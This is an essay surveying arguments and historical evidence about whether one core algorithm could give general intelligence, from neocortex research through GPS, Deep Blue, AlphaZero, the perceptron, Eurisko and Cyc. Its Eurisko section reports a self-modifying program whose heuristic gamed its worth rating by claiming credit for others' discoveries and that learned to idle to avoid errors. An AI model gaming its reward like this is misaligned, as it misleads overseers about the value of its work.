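The neocortex makes up most of the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the human brain. Different areas of it handle vision, touch, movement and speech. In the 1950s the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle found that in the area for touch, cells stacked above one another respond to the same kind of stimulus. In 1978 he proposed that such columns make up the whole neocortex and all perform basically the same operation. An area would be visual or auditory only because of where its signals come from and where they go. If he was right, one learning algorithm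 accounts for a large part of human thought, and engineers who discovered it would have something very close to a shortcut to artificial general intelligence.

Much of the early support came from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded from the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. *The life of the cortical column* describes how they found columns of cells that respond most strongly to lines at the same angle. In one five-hour recording from a spider monkey, that angle changed in 53 small, orderly steps as the electrode moved sideways through the tissue. Other recordings were much less orderly. The columns often turned out to be curved slabs, and Hubel and Wiesel eventually conceded that researchers had to broaden the definition of a column or accept that this system was not strictly columnar.

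*A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning* (2017) gives a modern version of Mountcastle's idea. It suggests that a single standard circuit underlies everything the neocortex does, because the circuitry is remarkably similar in all regions. But *Towards a “canonical” agranular cortical microcircuit* points out that the usual six layers vary a good deal in prominence and that the six-layer scheme does not fit many areas.

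No one has found clear edges around the columns either. According to *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (2026), responses in the touch area shift abruptly about every half millimetre, yet stained tissue shows no boundaries there. Mountcastle then suggested that the basic unit was a much narrower "minicolumn" with stronger vertical connections than sideways ones. Later measurements contradicted this, since 90% of the synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, linked to cells more than a tenth of a millimetre outside the minicolumn. *Möbius-strip-like columnar functional connections are revealed in somato-sensory receptive field centroids* quotes some critics who think columns are merely a by-product of how synapses form.

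These findings weaken the case for cortical columns more than the case for a common algorithm, because a network can follow the same learning rule everywhere without being divided into neatly separated units. But similar wiring does not prove that every area performs the same computation.

Hanson warns more generally against reading too much into the uniform appearance of the cortex. A computer program with 100,000 lines may spend 90% of its time on 100 of them. In a brain, where everything runs in parallel, the equivalent of those 100 lines would take up 90% of the volume. Researchers could then understand 90% of the brain as a simple structure that follows a simple algorithm and still hardly understand how the whole brain works.

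### The rewired ferrets

The best-known experiments on this question tested whether auditory cortex would handle vision if it received signals from the eyes. Nerve fibres from a ferret's eyes normally run to the visual part of the thalamus, a relay station in the brain, and to the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain. The auditory part of the thalamus passes signals from the ears to auditory cortex. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes how Mriganka Sur's group operated on newborn ferrets. The researchers destroyed the upper layers of the superior colliculus and cut the fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory thalamus. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus instead. The researchers did not alter the cortex's own connections.

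Once the ferrets had grown up, cells in their auditory cortex responded to light. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) reports that different patches responded most strongly to lines at different angles, which is typical of visual cortex, and that the sideways connections between cells also resembled those of visual cortex. *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex* reports that some cells also responded most strongly to movement in a particular direction. The auditory thalamus changed less. Fibres from the eyes formed clusters there as they do in the visual thalamus, but its cells kept their normal arrangement.

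A later experiment showed that the animals could use these signals. The researchers rewired one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. The ferrets still recognised lights as lights after the researchers destroyed the visual thalamus on that side, but largely lost this ability when the researchers then destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. They could still detect sounds.

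Makin and Krakauer nevertheless deny that the cortex can take on any function. The ferrets only had to detect a light, so nobody showed that they used the new map of angles. Makin and Krakauer think that the auditory cortex applied an operation it already had, signal detection, to a new input. The original experimenters similarly concluded that the primary sensory areas perform much the same operations whichever sense supplies the input. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* also reports that some cells in the auditory cortex of ordinary ferrets respond to light, so part of the response may have used connections that were already there.

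This interpretation fits Mountcastle's view, since he also thought that different areas apply the same operation to different inputs. But the experiments compared two areas that both do early sensory processing, and did not test whether either could take over planning or social judgement.

### Specialised regions

Areas of the cortex do the same jobs in nearly everyone, and Makin and Krakauer note that the map of the body in the areas for touch and movement is largely in place by birth. This could be evidence of inborn specialisation. But people also inherit the same main connections, so a single algorithm that received the same inputs in the same places would produce a similar map.

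Injuries are more informative because they show whether cells can take on new functions. In mice, each whisker has its own small patch of cortex. Makin and Krakauer describe a study in which researchers destroyed one whisker's patch with a tiny stroke. No cells in the neighbouring patches switched to that whisker. Some cells that already responded to it began to respond more strongly, but only after the researchers plucked all the other whiskers, forcing the mouse to rely on that one. Makin and Krakauer argue that such recoveries come from strengthening abilities that a brain area already has.

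Much learning also happens outside the cortex or depends on regions outside it. An animal that hears a tone just before a puff of air hits its eye soon learns to blink at the tone. A commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that this learning requires the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. If there is a pause between the tone and the puff, it also requires the hippocampus and part of the frontal cortex. Animals learn what to fear through the amygdala. A brain-like machine might therefore need several learning systems, though far fewer than 100,000.

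### Language and thought

Language provides some of the clearest evidence that people can lose one mental ability while keeping others. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson reviewed this evidence in *Language Is Primarily a Tool for Communication Rather than Thought* (2024). Some people with severe aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, can hardly produce or understand a sentence but can still do mathematics, solve logical problems, work out causes and effects, and judge what somebody else is thinking.

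Brain imaging supports the same conclusion. Scanners can measure changes in blood oxygen, which rises where brain cells are active. A network of areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes becomes active when people listen to or read sentences, but it responds little or not at all when they do mental arithmetic or solve logical puzzles, which engage other areas. The scans alone could not rule out that reasoning needs a little help from the language network, but the patients show that people can reason without it.

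Fedorenko and her colleagues also cite people whose language is intact but whose reasoning is impaired. They conclude that language is mainly for communication, including passing on knowledge, which fits Hanson's account of culture. But the patients who reasoned well after losing language had used it for decades before their injuries, so their cases can't show whether a person could have learned to reason that well without it.

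In humans, then, fluent language does not guarantee good reasoning, so the test claim fails for language if mastery means fluency. But the studies do not establish what a machine can learn from text, because they show only where an adult brain does its reasoning, and a book contains the results of its author's reasoning regardless of where in the brain it happened. A program that predicts such text may have to learn some of that reasoning, or it may find a simpler method. Brain scans of human readers cannot show which.

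### An undiscovered core

Byrnes combines evidence from chimpanzees, the genome and the cortex into one of the boldest recent arguments for special sauce. He thinks the cortex is more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from random settings, and that it is the secret of human intelligence. In his view, language models lack this "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and their developers compensate with huge amounts of computation and engineering. He writes that eight billion people share basically one brain design, and a person who wants to do industrial design can learn how. An AI with the same core could do the same without anyone adapting it to the task.

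He guesses that a single consumer graphics card could train such a system from scratch to human level. He expects that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence, meaning an AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field, would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. He thinks the discovery is probably 5 to 25 years away, but stresses that nobody knows.

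One objection is that somebody would have found such a core by now. Byrnes replies that people sometimes overlook simple things for a long time, such as wheels on suitcases, and that mathematicians can take many years to find an elegant proof. He admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that promise enormous profits, that dozens of theories of the cortex contradict one another, and that the simulations built on them are unimpressive toys. We would expect that record whether a simple idea is still missing or the cortex is just very complicated.

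Several commenters on the essay accept much of Byrnes's account but not his conclusion. One, who has built models of the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, thinks the cortex does roughly what language models already do and that the missing ingredients lie in the older structures below it. Another suspects that researchers have already found the core, because several different neural network designs now perform about equally well. Either commenter could be right about simplicity even if Byrnes is wrong that the cortex holds an undiscovered secret.

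Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that a simple core would make the remaining work quick. He says a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet they took many years of research to reach their present level. He also expects developers to build weaker, less efficient versions of any new method first, and to run them on very large computers long before anyone could train a superintelligence on a graphics card. Byrnes answers that those early versions would be too poor to attract attention, so most of the work would already be done by the time a version impressed anyone.

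Evolution gives a reason to doubt this. It proceeds by small changes, each of which usually has to be useful when it appears, so one commenter argues that the brain's algorithm must consist of many separately useful innovations, perhaps twenty. A machine with only some of them should already be worth something. The commenter concedes that one of the twenty might still provide most of the value. Another replies that engineers also developed the steam engine one improvement at a time, but somebody who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Each part of the brain was useful when evolution added it, but researchers are unlikely to discover the parts in the same order.

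## Chess, puzzles and toy worlds as test cases

The founders of AI wrote programs for puzzles, games and simulated tabletops, and looked for general principles in whatever made those programs work, rather than waiting for brain science to uncover the core of intelligence.

### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw began with the Logic Theorist, which produced its first proof in August 1956. According to Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), it eventually proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard work on logic. But everything in the program was specific to logic, and according to Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), the three men did not want to write one such program after another. In 1957 they started on the General Problem Solver (GPS), a single system that they hoped would model human behaviour in many domains.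 Newell later described it as an attempt at both a general intelligent system and a theory of human problem solving. He considered it the first program with pretensions to generality, because it kept the instructions for solving problems separate from the description of any particular task.

The key method in GPS was means-ends analysis. The program compared the current situation with the goal, picked the most important difference, and selected an action that would reduce it. If that action was not yet possible, making it possible became a new problem, which the program attacked in the same way. Newell and Simon took the method from records of volunteers who thought aloud while working on logic problems. The University of Texas at Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)* lists the program's parts: a set of states, the actions that change them, a procedure for finding differences, and a table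 that connects each difference with actions that may reduce it.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how this works. Three disks, small, medium and large, sit in a pile on peg A with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the pile to peg C one disk at a time, using peg B as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

Suppose the programmer has ranked the differences so that larger disks matter more. The most important difference is then that the large disk is on A instead of C. The program can't move it while the other two disks are on top, so its next goal is to move the medium disk to B. The small disk blocks that move, so it has to go to C first. The program therefore moves the small disk to C and the medium disk to B, then puts the small disk on the medium one to clear C for the large disk. Once the large disk is on C, the medium disk is the largest one out of place.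 The program moves the small disk to A, the medium disk to C and the small disk to C, for a total of seven moves.

No shorter solution exists. Before the largest of n disks can move, the other n − 1 must all be on the spare peg, and afterwards they must all move again, onto the largest disk. If T(n) is the smallest number of moves, then T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, and since one disk takes one move, T(n) = 2^n − 1. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take more than a million.

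### Combinatorial explosion

The solution gets long, but the program hardly has to search for it, because the ranking of the disks always shows what to do first. Most problems have no such ranking, so a program has to try out sequences of actions, and the number of sequences multiplies at every step. With 20 possible actions at each of ten steps, there are about ten trillion sequences. A computer a thousand times faster could look only two or three steps further in the same time. This growth, called the combinatorial explosion, is why methods that solved puzzles failed on larger problems.

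The applied mathematician James Lighthill, in the *Lighthill Report* (1973), singled out the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of disappointment in AI. Britain's Science Research Council had asked him, as an outsider, to survey the field. He found that in theorem proving the explosion rapidly cancelled any advantage from faster computers. Researchers had turned to heuristics, rules of thumb that tell a program where to look first, but Lighthill pointed out that these contain human experience. For example, a program that searches for a route through a network of possible situations needs a person's estimate of how close each one is to the goal. He considered this a serious setback for the more extreme hopes for AI, since part of the intelligence came from the people who supplied the estimates.

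GPS had the same weakness. It solved a variety of puzzles, including the missionaries and cannibals river crossing, but a programmer had to formulate each problem for it. Laird and Rosenbloom consider that formulation a key part of solving any problem. Someone planning a trip, for example, has to realise that location, tickets and money matter but the colour of the suitcase does not. GPS also had trouble organising its work, because its subroutines had no information about the wider problem and could go further and further along unproductive lines. People who thought aloud while solving problems often sketched a plan, went back to the details and then returned to the plan. A later version of GPS could plan in outline first, but it was never as flexible. In 1962 Newell acknowledged that most of the problems of organising such programs remained at least partly unsolved.

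Several parts of GPS proved useful elsewhere. Means-ends analysis became a staple of planning programs, beginning with STRIPS in 1971. Newell and Simon were frustrated with how GPS controlled its search, so they began writing knowledge as separate if-then rules, each of which applies whenever its conditions hold. Other researchers used such rules to build expert systems, which are programs that do one specialist's job. One of these, R1, only configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation, but by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. Muehlhauser also quotes the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who recalled that the field turned from general problem solvers to expert programs sometime in the 1970s, partly because general systems were so hard to build.

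Means-ends analysis was therefore general only in a limited sense. It applied to any task that a programmer could describe in the right terms, but describing the task and finding good heuristics for it turned out to be most of the work. This is evidence against means-ends analysis being the special sauce for general intelligence.

### SHRDLU and the blocks world

Some researchers responded to the need for domain knowledge by choosing domains so small that a program could know everything about them. At MIT, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert encouraged students to work on "micro-worlds", such as a table with toy blocks, from which they hoped to learn principles that would also apply to richer settings. Lighthill reports a similar argument for chess and draughts, that these games leave great scope for ingenuity while sparing programmers a lot of inessential detail. In 1972, able and respected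 scientists were still writing to Lighthill that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with knowledge on a human scale.

The most admired program of this kind was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his doctorate at MIT around 1970. Its world was a simulated robot arm and a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box. The user typed in ordinary English. When told to find a block taller than the one the arm was holding and put it in the box, SHRDLU worked out what "one" and "it" referred to, stated its interpretation and carried out the order. If a user mentioned "the pyramid" when there were several, it replied that it did not know which one the user meant. It could explain why it had moved a block, then explain that reason, and so on back to the user's original request. A user could also define a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, then tell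 SHRDLU to build one.

These dialogues impressed people because SHRDLU linked words to the objects on its table. ELIZA, a well-known program of the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords from what the user typed and putting them into questions. SHRDLU translated each sentence into a small program and ran it on a database that described the table. For "a red cube that supports a pyramid", it went through the objects, kept those that were red and cubes, and checked whether a pyramid stood on any of them. The database also helped it interpret ambiguous sentences. It could choose between the two readings of "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" by checking whether the pyramid was already on the block or the block was already in the box. To carry out an order, it broke the goal into subgoals, much as GPS did, and kept a record of them so that it could later explain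 its actions.

All of this depended on a closed world. The database gave the exact shape, size, colour and position of every object, so anything missing from it did not exist. Nothing moved unless the arm moved it. Most words had only one or two possible meanings, and Winograd had written a procedure for each. In an ordinary conversation about a missing parcel, nobody has a complete list of the objects involved, and the meaning of a sentence may depend on what delivery drivers usually do. Extending SHRDLU to such a subject would have meant writing new procedures and facts by hand, with no clear limit on what to include.

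Winograd himself became one of the critics. In a 1991 interview he said he had worked through SHRDLU's famous dialogue line by line. The program would probably have handled similar questions, but he had never tried to make it good enough for a stranger to use. He said the pressure was to produce something he could demonstrate. He and Fernando Flores had gone further in a 1986 book, arguing that understanding language depends on a background of shared human concerns that nobody can fully write down as facts and rules. Later programs suggest that they were too pessimistic about how much of that background a machine could pick up from text, but their criticism of hand-written rules has held up.

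Lighthill concluded that programs for tabletops and game boards worked when, and only when, their programmers had put in substantial human knowledge about the domain. He argued that computers had likewise handled language only where they stored very detailed knowledge of the subject under discussion, and that even a very small subject took a great deal of computing power and programming skill. He saw the same pattern outside toy worlds in DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. It was relatively successful, in his view, because its builders had studied the chemistry extremely carefully.

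According to a history Muehlhauser quotes, the Lighthill report was the basis for the British government's decision to end support for AI research at all but two universities. Lighthill described the report as a highly personal view, formed in two months of reading and talking to researchers.

Lighthill's diagnosis was sound for the programs he surveyed, but he underestimated what machines would be able to do. He thought that recognising handwritten characters was completely out of reach, and that machines could learn to recognise spoken words only from a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits. By the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques, and speech recognition is now routine. In both cases the machine still needed a great deal of knowledge about the domain, as Lighthill said it would, but it learned that knowledge from examples, more easily than he had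 expected.

The enthusiasts were also wrong to assume that methods that worked on small problems would work on large ones. The history of AI that Muehlhauser quotes says the techniques of the 1960s and early 1970s proved useless beyond carefully simplified problems in restricted areas. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM, a historian recalls that all his courses in the early 1990s used toy-sized exercises. He saw only in hindsight that what he learned about databases was a scaled-down form of something that worked in practice, while the AI methods, which relied on search, would have broken down in serious use. A small problem is a good place to develop a method only if the method's difficulties don't grow much faster than the problem.

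### Chess and Deep Blue

Chess seemed a better test case than a table of blocks because it requires thinking that people find hard. Newell chose it in 1954 for that reason.

Simon's belief that chess held the core of human intellect was more reasonable than it now looks. A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, so looking four moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, means about 1.5 million sequences. Nobody could examine them all, so a strong player apparently had to know what to ignore, and that seemed to be much of what intelligence is. Newell's 1955 design was meant to test whether an organised collection of rules of thumb could "pull itself up by its bootstraps" and learn to play good chess.

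Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a chess program that imitated the way people choose moves. Dreyfus reports that it lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. Programs that made less effort to imitate people were already doing better in other domains. Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which searched a tree of moves and scored the resulting positions, beat a former champion of Connecticut. Hao Wang's logic program, which used no heuristics, proved all 52 of the Logic Theorist's test theorems in less than five minutes.

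IBM's Deep Blue followed the same pattern on a much larger scale. In May 1997 it beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, by 3½ points to 2½ over six games. Its 480 special-purpose chips could examine about 200 million positions a second. To choose a move, it searched possible sequences of moves, typically to a depth of about twelve moves and further in forcing lines. It scored the position at the end of each sequence, assumed that each player would choose their best moves, and worked back to the move with the best guaranteed result.

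Speed alone would not have been enough. At 35 legal moves per position, there are about 3 × 10^18 sequences of twelve moves, which Deep Blue would have needed more than 500 years to search. Alpha-beta pruning, a method that several groups developed in the 1950s, removes most of this work without changing the result of the search. Once a program finds a reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it has already examined, it can skip the other replies to that move. In the best case, this reduces the number of sequences to roughly twice its square root, or about 3.7 billion, which Deep Blue could search in less than twenty seconds.

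The scores came from an evaluation function that combined about 8,000 features of a position, such as the safety of the king or a rook's control of an open file. Deep Blue's builders set most of the weights by hand, with help from grandmasters, who also prepared its openings. In Lighthill's terms, Deep Blue was a fast search that relied on a large store of human knowledge about one domain.

Very little of this was useful for anything else. The chips generated chess moves and scored chess positions, and the features meant nothing outside the game. Communications of the ACM concludes that computers mastered chess only with techniques that had little relevance to other tasks and no plausible connection to human thought. An earlier machine, HITECH, had an ingenious design that depended entirely on a numerical fact about chess. Newell had noticed that only 4,000 to 5,000 different legal moves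 can ever arise in the game. About twenty years later, a chance discussion of this led to HITECH's hardware, which stored all of these moves and tested them all against the current position at once.

Human players choose their moves selectively because they think slowly, and the founders mistook this for a requirement of chess. People who argue at length about whether chess requires intelligence overlook this simpler flaw in the original inference. Someone could still defend the old hope by counting only machines that play well while examining few positions, as grandmasters do, and a program of that kind appeared twenty years later.

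### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind presented in December 2017, learned by playing against itself, without human games or a hand-written evaluation function. Given a position, its neural network produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search uses these outputs to concentrate on promising moves. The network's values are random at the start, so the program plays badly. After each batch of games, training brings the move probabilities closer to the search's choices and the estimates closer to the actual results. A better network improves the search, which produces better games to learn from.

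AlphaZero overtook leading programs in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, using the same algorithm and almost the same settings for each. In chess it passed Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors. Critics objected to the conditions of the first match, but AlphaZero also won a longer match under revised conditions. It examined roughly a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish.

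AlphaZero therefore came close to what Newell wanted in 1955, a program that teaches itself to play good chess. It also weakens Lighthill's objection to heuristics, because no person supplied its estimates of how good a position was. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each of chess, shogi and Go, starting from random values each time, and the chess network could not play shogi at all. AlphaZero also needed the exact rules to work out what would follow from each move and to determine who had won.

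The researchers developed most of the method for Go and then applied it to chess, which is much the kind of transfer that early chess enthusiasts expected to make themselves. The program carried no skill from one game to another, because every network started from scratch. The experiment therefore shows that a program can become strong at each game without a head start from another, but not whether training on chess would have helped it learn shogi.

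AI Impacts had not investigated the claim that AlphaZero was a sudden jump in the ability to play several games with one system. But it asked whether anyone had previously put effort into that goal, since first attempts at a neglected goal often look like jumps. Some researchers had worked on it in competitions that Stanford ran from 2005, in which programs received the rules of unfamiliar games and had to play them shortly afterwards. Those programs were much weaker at chess or Go than specialised ones, but they needed only minutes of preparation, while AlphaZero needed hours on an enormous amount of hardware, so the two achievements are hard to compare.

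DeepMind later removed some of the restrictions. In 2019 it presented MuZero, which learned to predict the consequences of its moves without a simulator that contained the rules. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games and also learned Atari video games, but it still trained on each game separately and needed a score. In 2022 DeepMind turned the search for faster ways to multiply matrices into a single-player game, and a program based on AlphaZero improved on some of the best known methods. The method extends well beyond board games, to problems that people can set up as a game with clear moves and a score. Nobody knows how to do this for a task such as running a school, and the machine could not practise that task millions of times.

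AlphaZero is a partial shortcut if one counts the programmers' work, because they did not have to write a separate evaluation function for each game, a task that took years for Deep Blue. The machine still had to learn each game separately. With enough computing power, that may not matter much for three games, but humans perform far more tasks, and most of them have no exact rules.

### Lasting tools

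Defenders of this research say that it produced tools of lasting value, though not AGI. Newell and Simon received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 1975, and the citation credits them with contributions to heuristic search, means-ends analysis and list processing. The makers of the Logic Theorist developed list processing because no existing language suited the program, so they wrote their own. Their language introduced ideas that later became fundamental in computer science, including recursion, in which a procedure calls itself, and memory that a program claims as needed. Lighthill, a critic of AI research, agreed that its languages had proved invaluable in a wide range of programming. He added that ordinary computing laboratories had also developed excellent languages, so some of these tools might have appeared without any work on AI.

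A distinction in Newell's *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI* (1983) helps make the defence more precise. Newell observed that AI advances largely by tackling one task after another, crudely at first and then with gradual refinements. He also described a second dimension, almost independent of the tasks, made up of the functions that an intelligent system needs, such as representation, recognition and problem-solving methods. On this view, chess gave researchers a way to work on search, which could be valuable even if playing chess was not.

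Work on chess and toy worlds has produced methods that are useful elsewhere. Game programs have used tree search from the 1950s through AlphaZero, and planning programs still break goals into subgoals. Like arithmetic, these tools are useful in many domains once somebody has supplied the rest of what each one requires. Their success counts against the idea that every domain needs entirely separate methods. AlphaZero is the best evidence on that point, because it played better than Deep Blue without most of the chess knowledge that Deep Blue's builders had put in. But the success of these tools doesn't show that mastering chess or a table of blocks would bring most other abilities with it.

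## Projects built on one big idea, from the perceptron to today

Newell and Simon looked for general principles by writing programs for puzzles and games, while other researchers started with a principle and built a machine around it. The first such machine to become famous was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented in 1958.

### The perceptron

Rosenblatt thought that a network of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, could learn to recognise things from examples without anyone writing rules. The US Navy paid for the work and showed it to the press in July 1958. In the demonstration, an IBM computer simulating the network learned in about fifty attempts to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the device eventually to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of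 its own existence. The Navy hoped to spend about a year and $100,000 building a first machine that could read and write. The machine Rosenblatt later built had a 20-by-20 grid of light sensors and learned to recognise simple shapes and letters.

A perceptron unit multiplies each input x by a weight w, then adds up the results and a constant b. It outputs 1 if the total w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b is greater than 0, and 0 otherwise. The learning rule changes the weights and b only after a mistake. If the unit gave 0 and the right answer was 1, the rule adds each input to its weight and adds 1 to b. If the unit gave 1 and the right answer was 0, the rule subtracts the same amounts.

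Suppose a unit with two inputs has to learn "or", which means giving 1 when at least one input is 1. All its values start at 0. Shown (1, 0), it wrongly gives 0, so w₁ and b both become 1. Shown (0, 0), it now wrongly gives 1, so b returns to 0. After two similar corrections for (0, 1) and (0, 0), both weights are 1, b is 0, and the unit answers all four cases correctly. Mathematicians soon proved that if any set of weights gets every example right, the rule will find such a set after a finite number of mistakes.

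The theorem doesn't help when no such weights exist. One example is exclusive-or, in which the unit should give 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. This is the task on which Papert's small network needed 2,232 rounds of training. A single unit would have to meet four conditions:

- (0, 0) must give 0, so b ≤ 0.
- (1, 0) must give 1, so w₁ + b > 0.
- (0, 1) must give 1, so w₂ + b > 0.
- (1, 1) must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

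Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the first and fourth gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no values of w₁, w₂ and b satisfy all four conditions.

Rosenblatt's machine was a little more powerful than a single unit because it had an extra layer of units with fixed, random connections in front of the part that learned. But in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert proved that machines of this type have serious limits too. For example, such a machine can tell whether the number of black dots in a picture is odd or even only if at least one unit in the fixed layer is connected to every point in the picture. According to a textbook Muehlhauser quotes, funding for neural networks soon dwindled to almost nothing as a result.

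Adding a second layer of units lets a network compute exclusive-or. One unit detects that at least one input is 1, another detects that both are, and a third outputs 1 if the first is active and the second is not. Researchers knew this in the 1960s, but they had no good way to train the units in the middle, because a wrong answer doesn't show which of them caused it. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made widely known in 1986, solved this. It replaces each unit's abrupt switch from 0 to 1 with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight slightly changes the final answer. Calculus then gives each weight's effect on that answer, working backwards from the output, and training adjusts the weights accordingly. With much more data and computing power, multilayer networks came to dominate image recognition after 2012, and today's language models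 are networks of this kind.

The Navy's claims about the machine it was funding were badly wrong, but Rosenblatt's central idea, that a network can acquire abilities by adjusting its weights after mistakes, turned out to be sound. Many critics were too pessimistic, and assumed that a proof about single-layer networks applied to neural networks in general. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, judged the matter better than either side. In a 1963 article that Muehlhauser quotes, he called the simulation of nerve networks an important line of research with a long-range future, but expected little that was spectacular within a decade or two. Simulated networks then had a few thousand units at most.

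The perceptron's history poses a problem for the belief that one key idea is enough to build general intelligence. Its learning principle was available in 1958 but was of little use until researchers had added backpropagation, large collections of examples and computers millions of times faster. People also choose this example with hindsight, because they know that neural networks later succeeded. Nobody in 1970 could have known from the perceptron's failure alone that the idea would return.

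### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wanted a machine to improve its own methods of discovery. His first program, AM, described in his 1976 thesis, began with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics. One heuristic was that if something was very rarely true, a looser version might be more interesting. AM kept a list of possible tasks and always worked on the one it rated most promising. It arrived at the natural numbers, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. AM had no information that these were famous, and Lenat gave the concepts their usual names when he inspected its output.

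AM eventually stopped finding anything interesting. Lenat decided that it had used up its heuristics and could not invent new ones, so he wrote a successor, Eurisko, that could. Eurisko stored each heuristic in the same form as any other concept, with separate entries for its conditions, actions, past results and a number for its worth, so heuristics could operate on other heuristics. If one rarely applied, for example, Eurisko could create a version with looser conditions and try it. Heuristics with a higher worth ran more often, and some of the credit for their successes went to whatever had created them. In his obituary *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram recalls that Lenat expected these heuristics to be useful for basically anything at which human-like thinking is effective.

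Eurisko became famous through a tournament for the science-fiction game Traveller, in which players design a fleet of warships within a fixed budget. Most entrants in 1981 brought about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missiles. In a typical round Eurisko lost about 15 ships and its opponent about five, so the opponent would run out after four rounds and Eurisko after six or seven. Most opponents resigned within minutes. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982.

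Lenat did much of this himself. Each morning he removed bad heuristics that Eurisko had produced overnight and added others, and he credited the victory 60% to himself and 40% to the program. The runner-up in 1981, a human player, had designed a similar fleet. Still, Eurisko also worked on number theory and circuit design, and it carried at least one idea between domains. It had found that symmetry was desirable in circuits, so it made its fleets symmetrical too. This is a small example of what the transfer claim predicts, though it doesn't show that symmetrical fleets fought better.

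Some of the changes Eurisko made to itself were useless. One new heuristic soon had almost the highest possible worth rating, and Lenat eventually found that it was just adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable. On some nights the program came to rate avoiding errors as highly as making discoveries, so it did nothing until morning. Lenat had to put some of the code where Eurisko could not alter it.

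Eurisko eventually stalled, as AM had. It needed heuristics about heuristics to produce new heuristics, and those stopped being productive after a dozen or so uses. Lenat thought he could add more levels and that each would multiply the number of discoveries, but that the process would still end. As with accumulated culture, growth depends on how many new heuristics each useful one leads to. If the average is half, 100 heuristics grow to a total of at most 200. Growth continues without limit only if the average is at least one, and Eurisko apparently stayed below that threshold unless Lenat helped.

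Eurisko is therefore some of the most direct early evidence on the bootstrap claim, and it is unfavourable. The program had access to its own methods and ran for about 1,300 hours, but it kept needing new ideas from a person. However, computers of the time had very little computing power, and Lenat never published the code, so other researchers could not find out which parts of the program mattered or whether a better version would have kept going without that help.

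On the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built and that Lenat had wasted his life on what he did next. Yudkowsky thought Eurisko lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people move quickly through many possibilities. Hanson objected that Lenat had his own theory of what was missing, and he found that theory quite plausible.

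### Cyc

Lenat theorized that people keep having ideas because they know so much about the ordinary world and can always borrow from another part of it. A doctor, for example, might think of surrounding an infection the way an army surrounds its enemy. In 1984 he began a project called Cyc to give a computer this kind of common sense.

Lenat (1995) argued in *CYC* that a machine needs knowledge before it can learn by reading. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but it would mean the demonstrators if "feared" were changed to "advocated". A reader has to know something about police and demonstrators to see this. Lenat concluded that people would have to enter about a million basic statements by hand, and that the machine could then learn from text and by other automatic methods, starting in the mid-1990s. He wrote that he and his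 colleague Mary Shepherd had begun "knowing we had little chance of success", because they could see no alternative.

Cyc combined the long-route view with the bootstrap claim. Lenat agreed that intelligence needs an enormous number of separate pieces of knowledge, but his shortcut was to supply only enough for the machine to collect the rest.

Cyc's statements were facts too obvious for an encyclopedia, such as that you have to be awake to eat, or that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. The staff wrote them in a logical language so that programs could draw conclusions from them. Almost every such statement has exceptions, so Cyc treated most of them as true by default and compared the arguments for and against a conclusion. It also assigned statements to contexts, because people can usually see each other's noses, for example, but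 not in total darkness. At first the team attached a numerical degree of certainty to each statement, but they gave this up because dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. By 1995 the project had taken 100 person-years of work and had about a million statements that used 100,000 concepts.

Lenat's estimates of when the pump would start working by itself kept changing:

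| Date of estimate | Amount of knowledge | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
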